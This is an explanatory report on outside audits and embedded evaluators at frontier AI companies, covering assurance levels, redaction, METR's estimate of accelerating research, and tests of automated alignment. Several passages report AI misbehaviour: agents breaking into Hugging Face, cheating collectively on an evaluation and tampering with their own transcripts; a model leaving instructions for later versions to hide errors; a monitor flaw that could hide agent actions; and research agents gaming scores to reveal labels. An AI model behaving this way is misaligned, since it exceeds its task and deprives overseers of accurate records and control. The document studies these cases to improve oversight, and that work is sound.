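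Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. One way to identify these companies, they suggest, is by whether they produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the best at the time.

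In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment came soon, though they called both dates uncertain. The main obstacle is that an auditor would have to know that nothing important was missing, which is hard because very small actions can have large effects. For example, an engineer can turn off a safety feature in seconds, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

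High assurance also has to be continuous, since a company could make such a change the day after an inspection. The evidence that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Researchers are working on cryptographic tools to address this problem, but they have so far tried confidential evaluations only on small models. Brundage and colleagues want companies to start piloting AAL-3 anyway, using simpler methods where they can, such as giving auditors as much access as employees and rewarding whistleblowers.

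### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

An auditor can also ask the narrower question of whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review. They list six questions a company has to answer when designing one and describe three possible versions of the review.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
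| Who does the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What can they see? | High-level material, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and reports, plus staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
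| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; selected customers, industry bodies and officials get a summary | A summary; the selected groups get detailed results |
| What does a failure delay? | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in more key areas |
| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

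The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to run reviews and handle secrets but have little experience of frontier AI, so the fuller versions add specialists.

Outsiders learn very little from the minimalist version. Accountants could confirm from the board minutes that directors had discussed the framework without finding out whether any engineer had followed it, and the public would learn only that the review had taken place. Homewood and colleagues nevertheless consider the minimalist and more ambitious versions realistic for a company's first review. A company can combine elements of different versions, but some combinations make little sense, such as hiring an evaluation firm to read organisation charts.

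A control is a specific policy, process or technical measure that a reviewer can look for. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. The company assigns two people to watch the safety case, sets up one procedure for escalating incidents and another for sorting user feedback, reviews possible threats every quarter, and holds a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each of the five controls yes or no.

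Suppose all five answers are yes. The company has complied fully, but its safety case can still be wrong. For example, the company argues in its safety case that the model can't plan a cyberattack, because the model failed every test before release. In March, somebody outside the company builds a tool that lets the model plan one. Users don't report this, the quarterly review covers only threats already on its list, and the two people watching the safety case see no reason to change it.

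A reviewer judging whether a plan is sound has to ask whether these five controls would catch the important changes and whether the original argument was right. Homewood and colleagues call this an adequacy review and treat it as a separate exercise.

A company can improve its compliance record by promising less. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which it could not breach whatever it decided. Its former pledge to pause training gave reviewers something much more definite to check. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace optional wording with conditions that trigger a specific action. They also want reviewers to list the commitments that are too vague to assess.

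### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of an enormous training run, and a description of a company's security can help an intruder. Even access to a model's outputs carries some risk, because outsiders can use them to train a rival model or recover parts of the training data. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

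The hardest cases arise when the evidence auditors need is also a trade secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that what AI companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training method may be the main reason a company is ahead of its rivals. If it also teaches the model to hide its mistakes, an auditor can't properly explain the danger without describing the method.

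In an on-site review, auditors work at the company's offices or on devices it controls, and the company can record every file they open. This makes theft harder but can leave the auditors short of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

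The same record of opened files would also show the company what the auditors suspected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run their tests where the company can't watch or influence them, partly so that it can't prepare its next model for the same tests. Reuters reported that AI companies and evaluators had discussed having the companies' employees observe outside teams at work. An observer might deter leaks, but an engineer is less likely to criticise a manager to an auditor with a colleague in the room.

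Splitting the audit among several teams keeps any one outsider from learning every secret, but it also makes problems that span more than one team's work easier to miss. One team may learn that engineers turned off a filter on an internal model from March to June, while another learns that the same model could reach the servers holding the company's weights. Each fact might look minor on its own. A lead auditor who sees both teams' full findings would reduce this risk, but that person would know most of the secrets.

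Another proposal would bar evaluators from working inside two AI companies at once. This would make it harder for them to carry ideas to a rival, but there are few qualified evaluators, and each company would have fewer to choose from. Auditors would also be less able to compare companies. An evaluator who has seen how three companies protect their model weights is more likely to notice if a fourth protects them badly.

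AI could summarise sensitive documents so that auditors never see the originals, but the auditors would then depend on summaries that might be unreliable. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers. Someone could check a sample of the summaries against the originals, but that person would have to see those originals.

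Auditors can protect secrets by redacting what they publish. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Public readers would then lack the evidence needed to check the conclusion, and they may suspect that the company removed whatever was embarrassing. Auditors can reduce this problem by stating how much a redaction weakens the published case. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows this, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

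The best compromise is probably to let a small, carefully vetted team see everything on site and to redact only material that leaves the site. That protects the company without hiding connections from the auditors. This arrangement still needs a rule for refusals, because a company could call almost anything a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, so an auditor who is refused the incident log, for example, should not assume that it is clean.

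### How long a finding lasts

Some audit findings stay true even after a company changes its models, such as a finding that it used 2 million GPU-hours for safety research in March. But a customer deciding whether to use a model in November needs to know how it behaves then, and the audit may describe a version that has since been replaced.

A company can change a system's behaviour without retraining the model. It might connect the model to a web browser, relax a filter, edit the hidden instructions that accompany each request, or send some requests to a cheaper model. Any of these changes could invalidate a finding that was correct when the auditor made it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

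Good testing also takes time. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most of the severe risks it covers. If a company updates its model every two weeks, an auditor who spends four weeks testing one version will finish when that version is already two updates behind.

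If there is a 5 percent chance each week that the company changes something a finding depends on, the chance that the finding still applies after 26 weeks is 0.95^26, or about 26 percent. A yearly certificate would therefore probably be out of date for most of the year.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and re-examine models after a major release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as filters and the API's behaviour. Auditors could also look for statistical patterns in a model's answers that shift when its weights change, though researchers know little about whether such patterns would reveal a new filter or new hidden instructions.

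Compliance findings also go out of date when a company rewrites its framework, as Anthropic has done repeatedly this year.

Companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on an evaluator's test questions, and a model trained on them may pass without being any safer. Auditors therefore need to keep some questions private and write new ones for later audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose a live certificate that lists the conditions behind each finding, including the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changes materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviews it again. A material change does not yet have an agreed definition. The definition cannot include every edit to a filter, because auditors could not keep up, but it has to cover more than new models, because a company could otherwise give an old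 model access to its customers' bank accounts and keep the certificate.

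## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge on 12 September 2026 in an essay that called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, AFP reported in The Standard. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day, according to thezvi. Both companies have since chosen evaluators, but the main findings outsiders have published come from projects that began before the pledges.

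OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's list of its assessments, *Scheming research*, includes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo tested Sol for deception and sabotage, and for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It did not find evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

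OpenAI has also reported that during training Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's comparison may still be right, since the other models may be no better. But a tester who receives a nearly finished model is unlikely to see how such behavior developed, while an embedded evaluator might see it in the training records.

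### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic's first partner is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will evaluate Anthropic's models and red-team them, which means trying to make them misbehave in order to find flaws. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their highest level of audit would cost several million dollars a year. Money is therefore unlikely to limit what Faculty can examine, but the access it gets might.

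Anthropic will at first pay Accenture directly for its work, but told AFP that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also in talks with METR about METR doing parts of the embedded evaluation with its own funding. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

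### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of these resources, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible staff. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

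Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can test the first claim by looking at the rewards a model received in reinforcement learning alongside any reasoning it wrote down. If the model often earned a high reward after hiding a failed test, then training had taught it to hide failures. Apollo can also send its own queries to checkpoints from different stages of training, which may show when the behaviour began.

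OpenAI limits the inquiry to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. It may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence under a similar rule, though Apollo may describe the effect of the redactions.

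The terms are stricter for anything Apollo learns in conversation, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo has to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits the findings. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not that it concerned a monitor.

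OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule protects secrets, but it also discourages the employees who most need a private conversation from approaching the assessors.

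The other three assessors have different jobs. METR will carry out one assessment of alignment and another of monitoring, both focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will both assess models and help to fix them. It will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse models during training. They will publish their findings, but ITPro reports that their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, whom they will help to debug models and improve alignment.

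Critics object that these evaluators have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. In October, METR had proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than this proposal, Mother Jones reported. OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

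The criticism of the pledge seems fair, since employees are not usually limited to discussing approved topics with approved colleagues. The pilot may still produce good evidence on the four claims. Apollo does not need to read the company's Slack to find out whether training rewarded a model for hiding failures, but it would need similar access to learn of a problem that nobody had thought to include in the agreement.

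### What METR and Redwood found at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had already worked inside OpenAI twice during the summer. In the better-known case, they spent six days investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had at first allowed them only two days.

The three researchers found that the agents had used a shared message board to run large collective projects to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks. They also researched how to tamper with the transcripts of their own work, with some success. METR could freely describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information (METR, 2026).

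The tampering weakens the evidence because investigators rely heavily on transcripts to learn what agents did. An agent that alters its transcript can mislead both the investigators and the AI tools they use to read it. Investigators would want a second record that the agents could not access, such as logs of network traffic. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said afterwards that they lacked good approaches for overseeing what many agents are doing and trying to achieve when they work together. In six days, the investigators were able to show that the agents had knowingly exceeded their task, but they did not have time to study everything the agents had done.

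METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI let the two researchers see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices.

The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They did not report any agents using it. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The assessment covered the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while the work was under way.

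This is the clearest example so far of outsiders testing whether a safeguard works, and it took two people about three weeks. It also bears on Apollo's third claim, because if a monitor had such a flaw in July, a lack of alerts before then is weak evidence that no model attempted subversion. Apollo would have to look for attempts in records that do not depend on the monitor.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers cannot tell, then, whether the summary omits a serious finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Apollo's right to describe redactions is an improvement.

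### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic's research began with a Risk Report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on the risks from automating AI research and judged that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had framed them poorly. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before automating all of it. A company could correctly report that its model cannot replace a researcher even if its research is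 moving much faster because every researcher has fifty copies of the model to help.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. An outsider can use this material to test an argument closely, but it helps much less in checking whether the underlying numbers are right, for which METR needed the company's data.

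### The estimate that progress has doubled

METR received much of that data in its next project, which ran at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the project was separate from the embedded evaluators his company had pledged.

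Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training efficiency, headcounts, figures on training compute and on spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few data requests. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusions and its summary of this access.

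METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

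Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic gave in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR's access let it include newer models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue for a single jump at the Mythos model and no lasting change in pace. The internal models' scores make that argument much harder to defend.

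The index has weaknesses that access does not fix. It measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and a model may improve faster on those than on open-ended work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR lists both limitations, along with reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, in a text that uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

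METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say which findings depended on redacted evidence. It admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

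That argument has some force, because a description of a better training method is dangerous in the way he describes. But METR's staff disagreed among themselves about the evidence, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. When experts who have seen the evidence disagree, a reader who sees only their overall conclusion misses a lot of relevant information.

METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, from her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Under that policy, whether outside review is compulsory depends partly on the threshold for automated research, so METR's estimate could help an auditor check whether the company is following the policy. McCandlish said on 5 November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

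### The dispute over the 80 percent

METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has risen to 1.9 times the old pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

METR also examined whether faster growth in training compute could explain the acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had suggested that Anthropic might have made an unusually large one-time increase in its training compute. That would bring forward progress the company would otherwise have made later, and Anthropic could not keep repeating it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

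Tadepalli criticizes METR for saying little about research compute, which also covers experiments. Barlark's AI-written *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) summarizes the criticism.

The formula that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research compute an exponent of 0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and research compute stays on its old path, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But researchers who can write code twice as fast also have twice as many ideas to test. A sensible company would give them more compute, and if it doubled that too, progress would speed up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, for a combined factor of 2.

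On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, labour then accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent, attributing 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to research compute. The remaining 20 percent is still unexplained.

Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One Anthropic researcher said that people were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR did report that it saw no significant shortage of compute for experiments in the next 12 months. But a company can avoid a shortage by buying or reassigning chips as fast as its researchers need them. Tadepalli thinks METR should have counted that growth in compute.

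The table shows how much the answer depends on one number. It assumes that the pace has exactly doubled and that labour and research compute account for the entire increase. Both inputs are measured relative to the levels projected from the earlier trend.

| Research compute | Labour needed for a doubled pace | Labour's share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times trend | 3.5 times trend | 100% | 0% |
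| 1.5 times trend | 2.5 times trend | 74% | 26% |
| 2 times trend | 2 times trend | 55% | 45% |
| 3 times trend | 1.4 times trend | 29% | 71% |

Outsiders do not know which row best matches Anthropic, and they cannot work it out from estimates of how much AI helps its researchers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, which is compatible with any of the first three rows.

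In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. If that were true of all research labour, the formula would predict almost four times the old pace without any extra compute, about double what the benchmarks showed. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

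Tadepalli's split also has a weak point, because it assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. But Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI accounts for more of the joint effect. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of compute. Anthropic would then respond to a doubling of labour with only about 24 percent more research compute. Tadepalli finds it implausible that a leading AI company would have adjusted so little after a year, but this is an inference about how companies behave, and nobody outside Anthropic has the records to test it.

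METR may also have meant something different by its 80 percent. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth having, METR could reasonably credit AI with the result. Someone asking what would happen if researchers stopped using AI should count the extra compute as part of AI's effect, but a regulator considering a cap on research compute needs to separate the two. In the example where both inputs double, holding compute to its old trend would cut the pace from 2 to about 1.46, even with the same AI assistance.

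A quarterly record of Anthropic's research compute, starting before October 2025, would do much to settle the dispute. It would need to separate experiments from large training runs and from the compute that AI agents use themselves. METR may have seen some of this, since it judged whether compute for experiments would run short, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data it gave METR. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap applies less to a single growth figure than to a training method, because a rival that learned Anthropic's research compute had grown 1.5 times faster than its old trend would not know what the experiments were.

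### What each engagement can test

The table compares the engagements on the terms that the companies and evaluators have described. "Unclear" marks terms that public accounts leave open.

| Engagement | Access | Scope | Funding | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Works inside the company | Evaluation and red-teaming of models | Anthropic pays; Accenture also invests | Unclear |
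| METR on Anthropic's risk report | Redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to questions | The argument about automated research | METR takes no payment | Published its own critical review |
| METR on Anthropic's acceleration | Internal scores, training compute, about 15 interviews | Pace of progress, its causes and limits | METR takes no payment | Free to give its overall conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence, and METR can say so |
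| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Six days on site | Agents' behaviour and reasoning in the attack | METR takes no payment | Can describe scope and terms; OpenAI can redact other non-public information |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring | Code, documents, some staff | Weaknesses in the monitor | METR takes no payment | Broad summary; cannot independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, code, data and staff | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI supplies tools and compute; any fee is unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
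| METR at OpenAI | As agreed with OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | METR takes no payment | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved models, documents and researchers | Gaps in alignment tests | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems | Model internals during training | Unclear | Will publish findings; OpenAI's staff are the main audience |

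Most of these engagements test the effectiveness claim. Red-teamers at Faculty can try to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, Transluce can show that OpenAI's tests miss a kind of failure, and Apollo can find out whether anyone would notice a model working against its developers.

Some of them can also test a company's conduct. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, so METR could compare the monitor's records with those of the training run and look for unmonitored work. At Anthropic, METR's estimate of the pace of research is evidence about whether the company has applied its own threshold correctly, but neither engagement is a full compliance review.

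None of the evaluators has published a verified figure for safety compute. The work OpenAI described for its four assessors does not cover how it divides its compute, so their assessments are unlikely to show whether it kept its 20 percent pledge. METR came closest at Anthropic, where it was examining data on training compute in September when the company published its estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. But METR was measuring the speed of research, and the 6 percent figure is still Anthropic's own estimate.

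## Testing whether a safety plan would work

An outside evaluator with good access still has to decide what to test. No single experiment can show that a plan will keep future models safe, but a plan usually rests on several narrower claims, and outsiders can test some of them now.

Several companies hope to have AI systems do alignment research. Anthropic argues that this becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version of the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A company builds AI agents that can write code and run experiments, and confirms that they are not scheming. People and agents then work out how to align a slightly more capable generation and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming either. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the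 new agents, which help align the generation after that. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

### Four claims in one plan

| Claim | A test | Access it needs | A result that would count against the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents produce useful methods | Give agents and experienced people the same problems, and score both on tests they have not seen | Open models and published code for small problems; the company's own agents for the rest | The agents' gains vanish on the unseen tests |
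| Reviewers can tell good work from bad | Mix reports that contain planted errors with sound ones, and ask reviewers to sort them | Reports, code and full logs of the agents' work | Reviewers approve flawed reports almost as often as sound ones |
| Methods carry over to stronger models | Apply the same method to a series of increasingly capable models | Permission to train several generations of model, including unreleased ones | The gain shrinks as the models get stronger |
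| Safety work keeps up with capabilities | Compare the time it takes to fix new failures with the time between new models | Incident logs, test results and release dates over several generations | Fixes regularly take longer than the company takes to build the next model |

The plan needs all four claims to be true. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent.

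### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April Anthropic published a direct test of the first claim, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI's Superalignment team had also studied it, and Jan Leike, who formerly co-led that team, co-wrote the April study.

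The weak teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, the teacher judged which of two chat answers people would prefer, and the student learned from its unreliable judgments. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(student's score with the method − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

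If the teacher gets 60 percent of the answers right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80 percent, a method that brings the student to 70 percent recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent in five days, after 800 hours of combined work, for the $18,000 mentioned earlier. The agents worked separately but shared their findings on a forum. They did better when the researchers gave each one a different broad direction to start from, because agents that chose their own soon converged on a few similar ideas.

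The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring without limit, which let them use the test scores to guide their search.

Some agents cheated by changing their answer to one question and checking whether their score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a mathematics dataset, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it could score well without learning from the teacher. On a coding dataset, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely low, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

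The researchers then tested whether the methods worked in other settings. They moved two of them from chat answers to mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system. That method had recovered 78 percent of the gap between the small models, but it improved Sonnet's score by half a point, which was within the noise.

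Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out Sonnet 4.0's existing knowledge poorly. They had it choose between two answers with a single token and did not try letting it reason first. They may be right, but until somebody tests that, the third claim has no support from a production model in this study. One method on one model is also too little evidence to refute the claim.

### Ten failures in small models

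In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader task in August. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, mostly one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, invasion of privacy, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how the model's work is scored).

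Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

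For each benchmark, the program calculated the fraction of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which for two fractions is the square root of their product. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.4 on the other would score 0.6. If it closed 0.9 on one and nothing on the other, it would score zero, so an agent could not win by ignoring a hard benchmark.

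The best methods closed between 26 percent of the distance, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking. They closed 82 percent for deception. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in almost all audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

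Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not revise an idea after seeing its score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all 150 had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored higher than the rest. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

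One part of the study came closer to the actual plan, because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Sonnet's 156. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

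That result is impressive, but Sonnet was optimising its score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65 percent. The early version had already received some alignment-related training. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so a similar score doesn't mean the two models were equally safe in general.

The August study has two other limits. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would probably go through. The agents also need a benchmark to work on, so they can't fix a failure that nobody has noticed. Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the findings better. Together, the April and August studies support the first claim fairly well for problems that come with a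 reliable score.

### Whether reviewers can catch the errors

Much alignment research can't be scored reliably. Researchers have to judge whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a large one, or how much confidence ten overlapping results justify. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that people are systematically bad at such judgments. A company could therefore end up with a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of its agents was trying to deceive anyone.

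Mistakes made by AI agents doing safety research will probably be harder to catch than people's. If training rewards agents for research that reviewers approve, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots, so having one check another's work may catch fewer mistakes than an independent review would.

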